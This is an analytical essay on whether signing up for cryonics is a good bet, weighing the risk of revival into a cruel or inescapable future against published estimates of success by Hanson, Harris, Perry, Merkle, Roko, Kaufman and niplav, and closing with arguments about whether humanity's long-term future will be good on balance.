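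The danger worries some of cryonics' strongest supporters. Thau (2020), in *Cryonics for all?*, asks whether governments should pay for cryonics, encourage it or even require it, and argues for such policies from a general duty to benefit people. Thau regards the possibility that revivers would harm the revived as the most serious objection. The objection is more serious for a government than for a private buyer, because a buyer can choose to run the risk, while a government that required cryonics would impose it on people who fear a bad revival more than death. If everyone were in storage, though, revived people would not be rare specimens, so one motive for mistreating them would be much weaker.

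In many of the scenarios people have raised in online debates about cryonics, it matters that preserved people are rare. In a society only somewhat worse than today's, a ruling elite might see a few hundred of them as a valuable commodity. Historians might keep them from learning anything about the modern world, to avoid contaminating the evidence. A living museum might make them re-enact life in twenty-first-century America for a thousand years. Researchers might also use them to develop revival technology, since the first attempts have to be made on someone. A kind society would probably leave a person in storage if it could only restore them with serious brain damage, but a society that wanted specimens might revive them anyway.

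Other revivers might want to punish the people they revive. A theocracy might torture revived unbelievers in public. A less exotic possibility is punishment under changed moral standards. Some people today might like to see a revived slaveholder suffer, and people in the future might feel the same about anyone who ate meat.

A revived person can be trapped in a bad life without anyone wishing them harm. In Story's 2022 version, a person wakes with irreversible dementia, and advanced technology keeps them alive for centuries. niplav describes an "ascended economy", in which markets keep running without regard for human wishes and most or all other humans have died out. An investment algorithm revives its preserved clients because the contract requires it, but it has no instructions about what to do next and keeps them alive in maddening boredom for hundreds or thousands of years. Well-meaning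 people could also revive someone into a society that later turns cruel, in which case the captors never had to pay for the revival or have any reason to want it.

A commenter on *recreational cryonics*, a post about similar dangers, called this kind of worry the "Social Anxiety Objection" and compared it to a child's fear that the children at a new school won't like them. Shaw has a fair answer to the fear of being lonely or out of date: a revived person can make new friends. The school comparison fits that fear but not the fear of being revived into a situation one can't leave, because a child who hates a new school can still go home in the afternoon.

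### Whether an unhappy person could leave

Ettinger told people who feared the future that if they disliked what they saw on waking, they could "destroy themselves, or else climb back into the freezer". Shaw says much the same about immortals who get bored. If revived people could always choose to die, the worst revival would be a short unpleasant episode followed by the death they would have had anyway.

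A person in a trap can't leave, by definition, so the practical question is how often a miserable person would be in that position. Dementia could take away the capacity to decide. An upload can't stop running unless whoever controls the computer allows it. Many societies today try to prevent suicide, and one that could repair a frozen brain would probably be much better at preventing it. Story adds that ending one's life is hard even for people who are free to do so. Some revived people might therefore be deeply miserable but unwilling to die. They would be worse off than if they had declined cryonics, even though they were not in a trap.

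The option to end one's life greatly reduces the danger. Suppose that 20% of revivals lead to a life not worth living, and that one in ten of those people can't end it. Then 80% of revivals are good, 18% are worth roughly zero because the person can end them, and 2% leave the person trapped. The buyer gains on average unless being trapped is more than 40 times as bad as a good life is good. If nobody could end their life, that threshold would fall to four times.

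The one-in-ten figure is probably too low for the cases that matter most, those in which the revived person is miserable. Misery and captivity tend to go together, because someone who revives a person in order to use them also has a reason to keep them alive. A buyer who estimates how often future societies in general would forbid suicide, and applies that rate to these cases, will therefore underestimate the chance of being trapped in a miserable life.

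### Revival as evidence of a good future

If niplav is right that bad futures rarely revive anyone, revival is itself evidence that things have gone well. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect for any starting estimate. In terms of odds, it reads:

odds of a bad future given revival = prior odds of a bad future × (chance of revival in bad futures ÷ chance of revival in good futures)

This example uses the same invented revival chances as before, 10% in good futures and 1% in bad ones. Because revival is ten times as likely in a good future, being revived divides the odds that the future is bad by ten. Someone who thinks 90% of futures are bad starts with odds of 9 to 1 and ends at 0.9 to 1, or a probability of about 47%. Someone who thinks only 10% are bad starts with odds of 1 to 9 and ends at 1 to 90, or about 1%.

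The table below gives the chance that the future is bad, given that the buyer is revived, under other assumptions. Each column uses a different assumption about how likely the buyer is to be revived in a bad future compared with a good one.

| Prior chance of a bad future | A hundredth as often | A tenth as often | Equally often | Five times as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | 47% | 90% | 98% |
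| 50% | 1% | 9% | 50% | 83% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 36% |

So the argument helps both pessimists and optimists, but they still reach different answers. Suppose the chance of revival is 10% in a good future and 1% in a bad one. A pessimist who starts with a 90% chance of a bad future has a 1% chance of a good revival and a 0.9% chance of a bad one. An optimist who starts with a 10% chance of a bad future has a 9% chance of a good revival and a 0.1% chance of a bad one. If a bad revival is as bad as a good one is good, preservation is worth 89 times as much to the optimist, even though the two agree about what happens within each kind of future.

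It also matters why bad futures revive fewer people. Suppose that 90 out of every 100 futures are bad, and that in 81 of these civilisation has collapsed and nobody revives anyone. In the other nine, a cruel society survives and has a 10% chance of reviving the buyer, the same as a good society. The average chance of revival across all 90 bad futures is then 1%, and the chance that a revived buyer wakes in a bad future is again 47%. The whole drop from 90% to 47% comes from leaving out the collapsed futures, because the cruel societies are as likely as the good ones to revive the buyer.

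The case for leaving out collapse is strong. Someone has to keep refilling the liquid nitrogen, so a society in constant war would probably lose the bodies long before it could revive them. niplav's claim about stable totalitarianism is less certain. A dictator who is afraid of dying has a strong reason to fund research into revival, and a dictatorship could also take over after the technology exists. The buyer therefore has to ask how kind a society advanced enough to revive people would be. Story mentions the reply that such a society would probably be morally advanced too, and answers that nobody can know this.

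### Selfish societies and their motives

Some people in the online debates argue that bad societies would revive people more often than good ones. A kind society would revive the dead for their own sake when it was convenient, but might always have more urgent things to do, while a selfish one would revive them because it wanted something. If the respondents to the mailing-list poll were right that a civilisation able to revive the dead would probably choose not to, then kindness is a weak motive, and the few people who are revived may mostly be revived by someone who has a use for them. In the table above, a buyer who starts at 10% would then have to move right, towards 36%, instead of left.

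niplav has good answers to one version of this, the fear of waking up as an upload, or "emulation", and having to work as a slave. If emulations are common, competition between them will be fierce and free emulations will work for about as little as slaves would, so there is no profit in slavery. Employers would also prefer better workers. niplav cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that most emulations would be copies of fewer than a thousand exceptionally able people. If emulations are rare, on the other hand, they are unlikely to have much to do with cryonics, which is also rare. And a brain that has spent a century in a tank, preserved by outdated methods, would probably be harder to scan than a fresh one.

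niplav admits some weak points. Emulation and cryonics interest the same small group of people, so the two might meet even if both stayed obscure. The worry would also be reasonable if the law protected living and recently dead people from scanning but didn't protect the preserved.

Cost and competition matter much less when the captor wants a particular person or a person from a particular time. Someone born in 2300 might replace a revived person as a worker, but not as a witness to the twenty-first century. Creating new people, which niplav considers easier, wouldn't satisfy a captor who wanted to punish the guilty, because the new people would be innocent.

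Even so, any given buyer would be unlikely to be revived for these reasons. Suppose there are 500 people in storage, and a cruel museum wants ten of them. Each then has a 2% chance of ending up there, while a kind society that decided to revive everyone would revive the buyer for certain. The calculation depends on the chance that a society revives this particular buyer, which can be low even if the society is very eager for specimens, because it may not want many. A society curious about the past may not need to wake anyone, either. niplav's interrogation scenario assumes that the captors can't get the information from the brain without interrogation, but people who can repair a brain in detail may well be able to read it.

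### What revival instructions can secure

Customers can try to protect themselves through the contract. niplav quotes the 2012 agreement of Alcor, a large American cryonics organisation. Alcor promises to attempt revival when, in its "best good faith judgement", this is in the member's best interests. It also promises to be guided, where possible, by a written or recorded statement of the member's wishes. niplav suggests that members could use this statement to rule out revival as an emulation, revival after a certain number of years, or continued storage in an ascended economy, but warns that this is "not a failsafe measure".

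Such instructions are most useful when the revivers mean well. A member who would hate to live as an upload can say so, and a conscientious organisation will then leave them in storage. A member can also describe how much brain damage would be too much. Without instructions, a kind reviver might guess wrong about what the member wanted.

A contract gives the member very little protection from people who don't care about the member's wishes. It binds Alcor, and perhaps a successor, but not a thief, a conqueror or a government that has changed the law, and the member cannot sue. Story also doubts the assurances of today's practitioners, because they will almost certainly be dead before revival is possible. An instruction to end storage if society turned cruel would work only if the staff recognised the danger in time and still controlled the building. A contract therefore rules out some of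 the milder bad outcomes but not most of the worst ones.

Restrictions on revival also rule out good futures. A member who refuses revival after 200 years, for example, misses every good future in which the technology takes 250. If the limit removes good and bad revivals in the same proportion, it makes revival less likely without changing the chance of a bad future given revival.

### Motives without data

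No one has been revived yet, so the history of cryonics shows only what happens to people in storage, not how revivers would treat them. James Bedford, whom the Life Extension Society froze in 1967, is the only person frozen before 1974 who is still preserved, according to bheater. The others thawed when the companies storing them failed. Every known failure has therefore left people no worse off than if they had not been frozen, as Ettinger said it would, but all of these failures happened before anyone could have revived them and treated them badly.

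Arguments about motives give a buyer good reason to leave out futures in which civilisation has collapsed, and to worry less about slavery than about being a specimen. But the buyer can't use them to work out how often cruel societies would revive people compared with kind ones, and the decision depends heavily on that number. For a buyer who starts with a 10% probability of a bad future, the range in the table runs from 0.1% to 36%. If a bad future is ten times as bad as a good one is good, the break-even probability is about 9%, so this buyer should accept at the low end of the range and decline at the high end.

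A pessimist who starts out 90% sure that the future will be bad, with the same fear of a bad future, should accept preservation only if bad futures revive people less than a ninetieth as often as good ones, even if preservation is free. If they mostly expect collapse, that might account for much of the gap. If they mostly expect cruelty, they would need to believe that cruel societies almost never revive anyone, and nothing known about the motives of future people could justify that much confidence.

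## Cryonics calculations and their non-technical terms

Most published calculations of the value of cryonics leave out the possibility of a cruel future society. They include many other guesses about society, personal identity and the value of a future year of life, and these often affect the result more than the scientific estimates do.

### Hanson's $125,000

The economist Robin Hanson published one of the shortest calculations in 2009, in a passage that niplav quotes. It concerns a buyer who earns $50,000 a year:

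1. The buyer values a year of life at twice their income, or $100,000.
2. Each year after revival counts for about 2% less than the year before. An endless series of such years is worth $100,000 ÷ 0.02, or $5 million.
3. The buyer only half identifies with the revived person, which reduces the value to $2.5 million.
4. The chance of revival is 5%, which reduces it to $125,000.

This was about the price of the most expensive cryonics arrangement at the time.

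Only the last step depends on technology. In the second step, Hanson starts the discounting at revival, so the wait doesn't reduce the value. If the buyer also discounted the wait at 2% a year, a century in storage would reduce the $125,000 to about $17,000. The length of the second life matters much less, because its first 35 years supply half of the $5 million and the years after the first century supply only about 14%.

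Hanson's sum contains no bad revival. The extension below is not Hanson's, and its figures for the bad future are invented. Suppose a bad future is ten times as bad as the good one is good, so that revival into it is worth −$25 million. If 5% of revivals are bad, the average revival is worth

0.95 × $2.5 million − 0.05 × $25 million = $1.125 million

and a 5% chance of revival is worth $56,250. If 10% of revivals are bad, the average revival is worth −$250,000, and the same 5% chance is worth −$12,500. Doubling the chance of revival to 10% then makes cryonics worth −$25,000.

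If cryonics were free, the break-even probability of a revival being bad would be about 9%, as before. At a price of $80,000, a buyer should decline if more than about 3% of revivals are bad, and at the full $125,000, if there is any chance of a bad revival.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Published estimates of the chance of success run from under 0.2% to over 85%, and social assumptions account for much of the gap.

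Harris gives the six technical conditions in his list of thirteen a combined chance of 29% to 81%, and the seven social ones 0.8% to 18%. The chance that all thirteen hold is therefore 0.2% to 15%. He worries most about two of the social conditions. He gives a cryonics organisation a 20% to 60% chance of avoiding ruin through greed, incompetence or ideology, and gives humanity and the stored bodies a 20% to 50% chance of surviving nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules).

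Harris puts the chance that someone will be able to afford revival much higher, at 85% to 95%, arguing that anyone's memories of the twentieth century would be a valuable historical record. But that is also a reason to keep revived people as specimens, so a buyer who accepts his argument should probably raise their estimate of the chance of a bad revival.

Perry's appendix to the article accepts most of the technical figures and rejects the way Harris combines the social ones. Multiplying probabilities in this way is correct only if the conditions are independent, and Perry thinks they mostly depend on how many people come to support cryonics. In a society full of cryonicists, revival would be legal and permitted, and few people would call it too expensive. Perry expected such support to follow if scientists learned to preserve a brain reversibly, and replaced Harris's seven terms with this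 formula:

chance of a good social outcome = s × [v × y + (1 − v) × z]

Here s is the chance that a body stays in storage for the next twenty years (75% to 95%), and v is the chance that scientists achieve reversible brain preservation in that time (60% to 90%). The chance that things go well afterwards is y if they succeed (85% to 95%) and z if they don't (1% to 50%). The formula gives 39% to 86%. Combining this with Perry's technical estimates gives an overall chance of 13% to 77%.

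Perry's twenty-year period ended in 2009, and no one had reversibly preserved a brain by then. For someone still in storage at that point, only z applies, and the overall chance on Perry's own figures falls to between 0.3% and 45%. Perry's model handles connected risks better than Harris's, but its answer depends heavily on one forecast, which turned out to be wrong.

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle, on a page with the same title as Harris's article, puts the chance of success at 85% or more if preservation is good, nanotechnology is developed and used to revive people, and there is no dystopia. The main remaining risk is dementia before death. The same conditions also remove most of Harris's terms. If a buyer also assumes that the cryonics organisation survives, Harris's other figures give roughly 86% to 97%, so the two hardly disagree about the risks that are left.

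Merkle's condition is also narrower than the word "dystopia" suggests, since the futures it sets aside are mostly ones in which civilisation collapses. A stable, cruel society that revives people would count as a success, because Merkle's table of outcomes lists only "live" and "die".

Two estimates from online forums lie between these extremes and below them. Roko multiplied five probabilities:

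- civilisation survives for long enough: 50%
- the buyer's body reaches storage quickly and intact: 80%
- preservation keeps the relevant brain structure: 75%
- nobody destroys the body in storage, for example through financial mismanagement: 80%
- someone revives the buyer into a pleasant society: 95%

Multiplying the conditions' probabilities gives about 23%. A commenter lowered the last condition from 95% to 25%, gave preservation and storage lower odds, and added two conditions, reaching 3 in 2,048, or about 0.15%.

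In *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?*, Jeff Kaufman (2011) listed 31 ways cryonics could fail, from botched paperwork to a future in which nobody wants to run a simulation of the buyer, and estimated a 1 in 567 chance that it would work. Kaufman estimated each probability assuming that nothing earlier in the list had gone wrong, which deals with Perry's objection. For instance, the chance that every cryonics company fails is estimated only for futures in which society has survived.

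| | Chance of success | Social terms | Quality of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson (2009) | About 7%, from ten steps | Civilisation survives and advances; organisation survives; someone may and will pay | 80% chance that life is worth living |
| Harris | 0.2–15% | Organisation, economy, law, development and survival of nanotechnology, price, permission | None |
| Perry | 13–77% | One combined term | None |
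| Merkle | 85% or more | Assumes no collapse; treats failure of the organisation as unlikely | None |
| Roko | 23% | Civilisation survives; organisation survives; someone revives the buyer | Part of the last term, at 95% |
| Kaufman | 0.18% | Extinction, collapse, law, failure of companies, lack of interest, price | None in the list |

### When a bad life counts as a failure

Hanson and Roko include the quality of the revived person's life as one more condition for success. A person revived into misery then counts as a failed case with a value of zero, the same as a person who thawed in storage. Zero is right if the person can end that life at once, but far too high if they cannot end it.

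Roko's first four conditions have a combined chance of 24%, which the last condition divides into 22.8% for a good revival and 1.2% for everything else. Roko doesn't divide the 1.2% between never waking up and waking up somewhere terrible. If all of it were terrible revivals, the gamble would break even with a bad future 19 times as bad as the good one is good. If the last condition had the commenter's 25% chance instead, then on the same assumption the gamble would break even with a bad future only a third as bad as the good one is good. So anyone who adapts these lists should split the last term in two, one for whether anyone revives the buyer and one for what happens next.

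Roko considered hell separately, and was willing to accept a chance of an inescapable hell as high as the chance of a very nice world. Under standard utility theory, this means that Roko considers hell no worse than the nice world is good. Roko explained this by saying "I am a risk taker".

Hanson, whose *Cryonics Chances* John Clark forwarded to a mailing list, returned to the subject in July 2024 with eight polls, each about one step towards success. One was the poll about whether a civilisation able to revive people would do so. The seventh was about the chance that the revived person's quality of life would be "not terribly worse than yours now", and the eighth was about whether the respondent valued that future life enough to pay for it. Respondents worried least about these two steps, and Hanson's curve-fitting produced a median above 100% for the seventh. He concluded that people who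 want to sell more cryonics should mostly ignore both.

That is reasonable marketing advice, but a buyer shouldn't follow it. If any of the first six steps fails, the buyer stays dead and has lost only the fee, but a failure at the seventh could harm the buyer far more than success would have helped.

Kaufman dealt with price and quality outside the list. In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities*, the version on his blog, he estimated that he would pay $10,000 a year for a guaranteed benefit of this kind. At an actual price of about $300 a year, he would sign up if the chance of success was at least 1 in 33. He added in a footnote that millennia of life at very high quality seemed "a lot less likely" to him than mere revival. If 5% of revivals were bad, and ten times as bad as the good ones were good, an average revival would be worth 45% as much as a good one, and Kaufman would need a chance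 of success of about 1 in 15.

### The price of a future year

niplav put a dollar value on each year after revival and then multiplied by a very large number of years. The value is $50,000, a figure that many health insurers use as a standard when they decide whether to pay for a new treatment. niplav chose it as a conservative estimate, since an Australian figure was more than three times as high, and noted that it is close to what a person would earn by working every waking hour of a year at $10 an hour.

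Insurers use that number to decide how much to spend on a year of health in a society they know, so it is a poor guide to the value of a year in an unknown one. Because the number is always positive, niplav's basic model can't give revival a negative value. niplav defends this partly by arguing that people would rarely be revived in bad futures.

The other main inputs are a 5% chance of revival and 4,260 years of life afterwards. niplav halved the roughly 10% suggested by surveys and earlier estimates because people who answer such questions tend to like cryonics. The 4,260 years are the average of three guesses about how long people would live if they no longer aged. In the model, signing up is worth $848,035 for a 20-year-old and about $3 million for a 40-year-old, who is more likely to die before medicine can stop ageing.

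niplav doesn't discount later years at all, and this affects the answer more than anything a laboratory could discover. Without discounting, 4,260 years at $50,000 are worth $213 million. At Hanson's 2% they are worth $2.5 million, or 85 times less. Even certainty that revival would work would only multiply niplav's 5% by twenty.

niplav also ran a simulation, in which a program draws each input at random from a range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The mean value of signing up at 20 was $18 million, but the median was about −$100,000. In a typical run the buyer pays the fees and gets nothing back. niplav's explanation is that treatments for ageing usually arrive first, so the buyer never needs preservation. The mean is positive because a few runs contain enormous benefits. The middle 90% of results ran from about −$2 million to $58 million, and the extremes were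 −$39 billion and $20 billion.

The simulation allows the future to be bad, and niplav describes good and bad developments as equally likely. But the average year after revival must still have a positive value in the simulation. If it were worth nothing, the expected benefit would be zero and the mean would be roughly minus the fee. The $18 million comes from this assumption of a positive value. Someone who thought the average year would be slightly worse than death would get a large negative mean from the same program.

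The simulation also draws the length and quality of life after revival separately. The median length is about 1,300 years and the mean is 32,000, whether the life is good or bad. For a bad life, such lengths are realistic only if the person can't end it.

### New technical evidence in an old list

About a year after his first estimate, Kaufman asked five other people to go through a similar list, and published the results in *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*. The overall estimates ranged from about 1 in 2 to Kaufman's own 1 in 1,500. He had become more pessimistic after reading a neuroscientist's comment arguing that preservation irretrievably destroys details of the connections between brain cells. Kaufman now put the chance that the process fails to save enough at 95%, while the most optimistic member of the group put it at zero.

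The survey of neuroscientists by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues is a better basis for estimating the chance of adequate preservation than one person's comment. Replacing Kaufman's 5% with the survey's median of 41% would improve his overall odds from 1 in 1,500 to about 1 in 180. The survey's two clusters of answers, at 10% and 75%, would give 1 in 750 and 1 in 100. The substitution is rough because the survey covered an ideally preserved brain and at least some memories, while Kaufman was estimating the chance that ordinary practice preserves everything that matters.

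None of these figures comes near the 1 in 33 that Kaufman needed. Even if preservation were certain to save everything, the odds would only be 1 in 75. His other doubts include whether companies will survive, whether anyone will develop a way to read a preserved brain, and whether anyone will choose to use it on him.

### Whether an uploaded copy is you

In many of these lists, revival means being uploaded. Hanson expects uploading to be the first workable method of revival. In a 2009 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan objected that an upload would be "merely a simulation" and that making one would not extend anybody's life.

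Caplan says he asked Hanson whether you would still be alive if someone uploaded you while you were living and then blew your biological head off with a shotgun. Hanson answered, "I'd say that I just got smaller." He added that it all depends on what you choose to define as you. Caplan replied that if so, people could live almost forever by identifying with their writings or with carbon. Hanson said there are limits to what a person can identify with.

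Caplan's example is good because the original and the copy exist at the same time. They can have different experiences, and a person about to be shot would probably take little comfort in knowing the copy was safe. One commenter made the same point by imagining a mad scientist who plans to kill you and let a clone with your memories take over your life. It is hard to see why the copy should become you merely because the original dies first.

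Defenders of uploading reply that people already survive the gradual replacement of much of the matter in their bodies. They argue that the pattern persists and that a computer could in principle continue it. Another commenter asked Caplan about a brain destroyed and then rebuilt neuron by neuron in the same configuration. If the rebuilt brain would still be you, then the original cells aren't essential, and Caplan has to explain why changing the material would matter. But he could deny that it would be you, and no experiment would prove him wrong, because an upload would remember your life and sincerely report having survived whether or not it was you.

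In 2010 Caplan explained how much the decision to sign up for cryonics depends on whether a simulation of a person counts as that person (Econlib). If cryonics had a 5% chance of giving Hanson ten extra years of healthy life, Hanson would be right to sign up, and his wife, who disliked the idea, would be wrong. If it had a 5% chance of creating a mere simulation and a one-in-a-million chance of reviving Hanson himself, signing up would be an undue burden on his family. By Hanson's calculation, a one-in-a-million chance of a life valued at $5 million is worth $5. Hanson and Caplan could therefore agree completely about the technology while Hanson valued the contract at $125,000 and Caplan valued it at $5.

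Three points could narrow the disagreement. Carl Shulman suggested in the comments that Caplan add a factor for the chance that future people rebuild the biological brain instead of copying it, and doubted that this would be enough to make cryonics a bad bet. Ben Best, then president of the Cryonics Institute, wrote that most cryonicists hope to get their bodies back and only a small minority want to be uploaded. A buyer who is unsure whether an upload would be them can also include that doubt as a probability.

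Hanson's factor of one half measures how much the buyer cares about the revived person, not the probability that the two are identical. His ten-step estimate includes a similar condition, an 80% chance that the buyer could identify with the upload as strongly as with a child. If the 5% in his dollar calculation is the ten-step estimate rounded down, he has discounted for identity twice.

Doubts about whether an upload would be you should reduce fear as well as hope, because a tortured upload would be no more you than a happy one. In the formula, the identity factor multiplies the good and bad outcomes alike, so it can make cryonics not worth its price, but it can't make a bad gamble good. A person who half identifies with a happy upload but fully fears waking up as a miserable one has, without noticing, doubled the weight of the bad future relative to the good one. The one consistent reason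 to keep some of the fear is that a person might think the upload would be a stranger and still not want to cause a stranger's suffering.

### Valuing a life before it has changed you

Even if the revived person is you, you may be unable to judge what their life would be worth. Story applies an idea of the philosopher L. A. Paul, who calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person what something is like, which they couldn't have learned otherwise, and also changes their central preferences and goals. Having a first child is a standard example. Before the birth, the parent doesn't know what being a parent is like. They also can't judge it by their current goals, such as travelling the world, because they may no longer have those goals afterwards.

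Story thinks living in the distant future would probably be transformative too. Someone in 400 BCE could not have said with any confidence whether life in the United States today would benefit them, even if it would have. Story's objection is that the buyer has no good way to decide what value to give a good revival. A separate worry, that a revived person would fit in badly, like a refugee in a strange country, is a reason to lower that value.

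Prospective parents can ask people who have children, but a cryonics buyer has nobody to ask. The buyer can judge extreme futures more easily, since constant pain is bad for people with almost any goals, and most people would want health and company. Ordinary futures are the hardest to judge. The tedious virtual world, which Story describes as a trap, might not be one for someone who had changed over centuries of living there.

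niplav replies to a related worry by pointing out that people adapt. Most humans who ever lived would find a modern city with its calendars and schedules very strange, and its residents think it normal. This is a good reason to expect revived people to cope. But it also raises the question of whose judgement counts. Suppose a society altered its revived people until they were contented servants. They would rate their lives highly, and the people who signed the contracts might have preferred to stay dead. Expected value theory needs one utility for that outcome, and it can't tell the buyer which of the two people should supply it.

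In the extended version of Hanson's calculation, the break-even probability depends heavily on the value of a good life, which is uncertain. With the bad future fixed at −$25 million and no fee, halving Hanson's value for a good life would lower the break-even probability from 9% to about 5%, while doubling it would raise the probability to about 17%.

Story doesn't conclude that choosing cryonics is irrational. Paul allows that people can rationally choose a transformative experience to find out what it is like and who they will become, and Story reports that curiosity about the future is a common motive among people who sign up. But curiosity doesn't remove the danger of a trap, because someone revived into one would also find out what the future was like.

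### How a long list changes the answer

In Harris's method, each extra condition multiplies the total by a number below one, so a longer list gives a lower answer unless the other probabilities rise to compensate. Harris pointed out that thirteen conditions at 95% each give only 51%. He concluded that people who look at one step at a time are too optimistic about complicated schemes.

Merkle draws the opposite lesson. Someone might require that civilisation survives, that the cryonics organisation survives, and that someone can pay for revival. But if the organisation survives, civilisation has too, and the resources are probably there. If the three conditions always held or failed together, with a 50% chance of holding, the right answer would be 50%, but multiplying them as if they were independent would give 12.5%.

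Kaufman's conditional probabilities avoid that mistake, but they don't correct for people's reluctance to give extreme answers. A commenter on his 2012 post calculated that if nobody will call any step more than 99% likely, a process with a hundred steps will be given at most about a 37% chance of success, however reliable it is. The same reluctance can also inflate estimates. If nobody will give any route to success less than 1%, a list of a hundred independent routes will produce an estimate of at least 63%.

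In the best-known experiments on this, in 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a branching diagram of the reasons why a car might not start, and asked how often each branch would be the cause. Other people saw a diagram with several major branches missing. They should have added the missing causes' share to the branch for all other problems, but they raised that branch's share by far too little. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. People also judged a cause to be more important when the diagram showed it as two branches instead of one.

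A commenter on Kaufman's post complained that nobody had checked how often cars actually fail for each reason. Without those rates, the experiments show that the form of the list changes people's answers, but not which list gives the most accurate answers, since people may overlook real problems with a short list and overestimate them with a long one.

Respondents to Hanson's 2024 polls may have been more optimistic about cryonics as a whole than about its individual steps. Hanson gives the product of the median answers for the steps as 0.099%, close to the 0.063% that respondents gave when he asked directly for the total, and he takes this as a sign that the totals are believable. But the medians he reports for the first six steps are about 31%, 31%, 8.5%, 28%, 19% and 2.7%. These multiply to only about 0.001%, even if the last two steps are certain, so at least one of the published figures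 must be wrong. If the medians are right, the direct estimate was about fifty times higher than the product of the estimates for the steps.

Historical records can correct some of these guesses. Kaufman's list implied an 86% chance that something would go wrong before or during preservation, and a commenter objected that actual cases fail much less often. Kaufman replied that part of the 86% came from problems nobody can check yet, such as whether the process saves enough of the brain. Without those, his figure would still be about 66%. His four entries marked "Other" together cut the odds of success from about 1 in 147 to 1 in 567.

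Kaufman's list contains 31 ways a cryonics buyer could end up dead, but it omits the non-technical risk of being revived into a miserable life. The fault-tree experiments suggest that a buyer who works through the list will probably give too little thought to that risk because it is missing. Someone who has just read about futures with museums, theocracies and interrogators is likely to give it too much.

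### Which assumptions can reverse the answer

These calculations help show which assumptions matter. The table below changes one assumption at a time from the extended version of Hanson's calculation, in which 5% of revivals are bad and cryonics is worth $56,250 before the fee.

| Assumption | Gloomier figure | Result | Rosier figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of revival (5%) | 1% | $11,250 | 10% | $112,500 |
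| Identification with the revived person (half) | A tenth | $11,250 | Full | $112,500 |
| Discount rate (2%) | 5% | $22,500 | 1% | $112,500 |
| Chance that a revival is bad (5%) | 10% | −$12,500 | 1% | $111,250 |
| How many times as bad as the good future is good (10) | 100 | −$506,250 | 1 | $112,500 |

Either of the last two assumptions can make cryonics harmful, while the first three, if their values are positive, can at worst make it too expensive.

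A buyer can't learn from the table which column to believe. A precise result can also come from imprecise inputs. For example, niplav gives a figure of $848,035 but warns readers to attach "gigantic error bars". Neuroscientists can narrow the range in the first row. The second, third and fifth rows depend largely on what the buyer cares about and fears, and the fourth is a forecast about society.

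## Arguments about whether the long-term future will be good

As far as later generations are concerned, preventing human extinction is worthwhile only if the future that follows is good on balance. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth 1% of the difference in value between the average future with humans and the average future without them. Futures with humans could contain trillions of lives or more, so the difference is probably enormous, but it could be positive or negative. If it is negative, people who work to prevent extinction are doing enormous harm.

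Someone with a person-affecting view can mostly set this question aside, because almost none of the trillions of people who might live in the future exist yet, and extinction would clearly be bad for the eight billion people alive now. Most writers on the subject assume instead that every future life counts and that adding a happy life makes the world better.

For a cryonics buyer, revival is evidence that things have gone well, but MacAskill (2025) notes in *Better Futures* that a world that needs saving from extinction is more likely than average to be badly coordinated. Suppose half of all possible worlds are well run, with a 1% risk of extinction, and half are badly run, with a 20% risk. Removing the risk everywhere would save twenty badly run worlds for every well-run one. The futures that prevention adds may therefore be worse than average.

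### Extrapolating from the present

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz start by imagining that humanity spreads to other planets more or less as it is now, taking its farms and wildlife along. They focus on space settlement because nearly all the people and animals who might ever live would live in such futures.

Human lives look good on balance, though the evidence is not strong. In most countries more than half of people say they are rather happy or very happy, and suicide accounts for only 1.7% of deaths in the United States. But people with miserable lives often stay alive for their families or because they fear a failed attempt. The suffering of the worst-off could also be intense enough to outweigh the mild contentment of everyone else.

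Animals are the bigger problem for the view that the future will be good. There are three or four farmed land animals and about thirteen farmed fish for every human. Most of the land animals live on factory farms, in conditions that probably make their lives worse than not living at all. There are also between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders for each human. Small animals typically have huge numbers of offspring, most of which die soon after birth, often painfully. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect animals to become rarer relative to humans, but they don't know whether the average wild animal's life is good or bad.

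One model adds up the good and bad in the long-term future. The total is positive if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number.

Whether the total is positive can depend on whether lives are weighted by neuron count or by its square root. Suppose, for illustration, that a human has 86 billion neurons and an insect has 100,000. One human then counts for as much as 860,000 insects by neuron count, but only about 930 by square root. If a future has a million insects per human, and an insect's life is half as bad, relative to its weight, as a human's is good, then by neuron count the insects subtract about 0.6 for every 1 that the human adds, so the total is positive. By square root they subtract about 540, so the total is negative. With 100 million insects per human, the low end of today's estimates, the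 total would be negative under both weightings.

Counting neurons can't settle whether to use the count itself or its square root. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also say they have little confidence in several factual inputs, including how well insects' lives go and whether humans will ever improve the lives of wild animals. Changing these inputs could reverse the result again. They conclude that extrapolation leaves it unclear whether the future will be good or bad overall, which seems right.

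Extrapolating from trends instead of present conditions doesn't help much. Over the last two centuries, people have become richer and healthier, and most countries have abolished slavery. Over the last century, people have invented factory farming, which now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. A forecaster in 1900 who extended the trend in human welfare would have been roughly right about humans but would have missed factory farming, which may be the largest source of suffering that humans cause.

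### What future people will want

A more general argument is that future people will have very powerful technology, so the future will depend on what they want. Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare these goals with the values that people today would reach after long reflection. Future people might share those values, care about unrelated things, or want the exact opposite. The last possibility seems by far the least likely, because very few of the many possible goals involve wanting others to suffer. For example, an AI that cared only about making paperclips would not object to people being happy, though it might kill them to use their atoms.

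This argument can work even if most futures are bad. Take another invented example, in which an empty universe is worth zero:

| Who controls the future | Chance | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who want others to flourish | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| People indifferent to others | 89% | −5 | −4.45 |
| People who want others to suffer | 1% | −100 | −1 |

The expected value is about 4.6, although 90% of the futures are worse than nothing. The good futures outweigh the bad ones because people in the good futures deliberately use their resources to produce happiness, while most of the suffering in the bad ones is a by-product.

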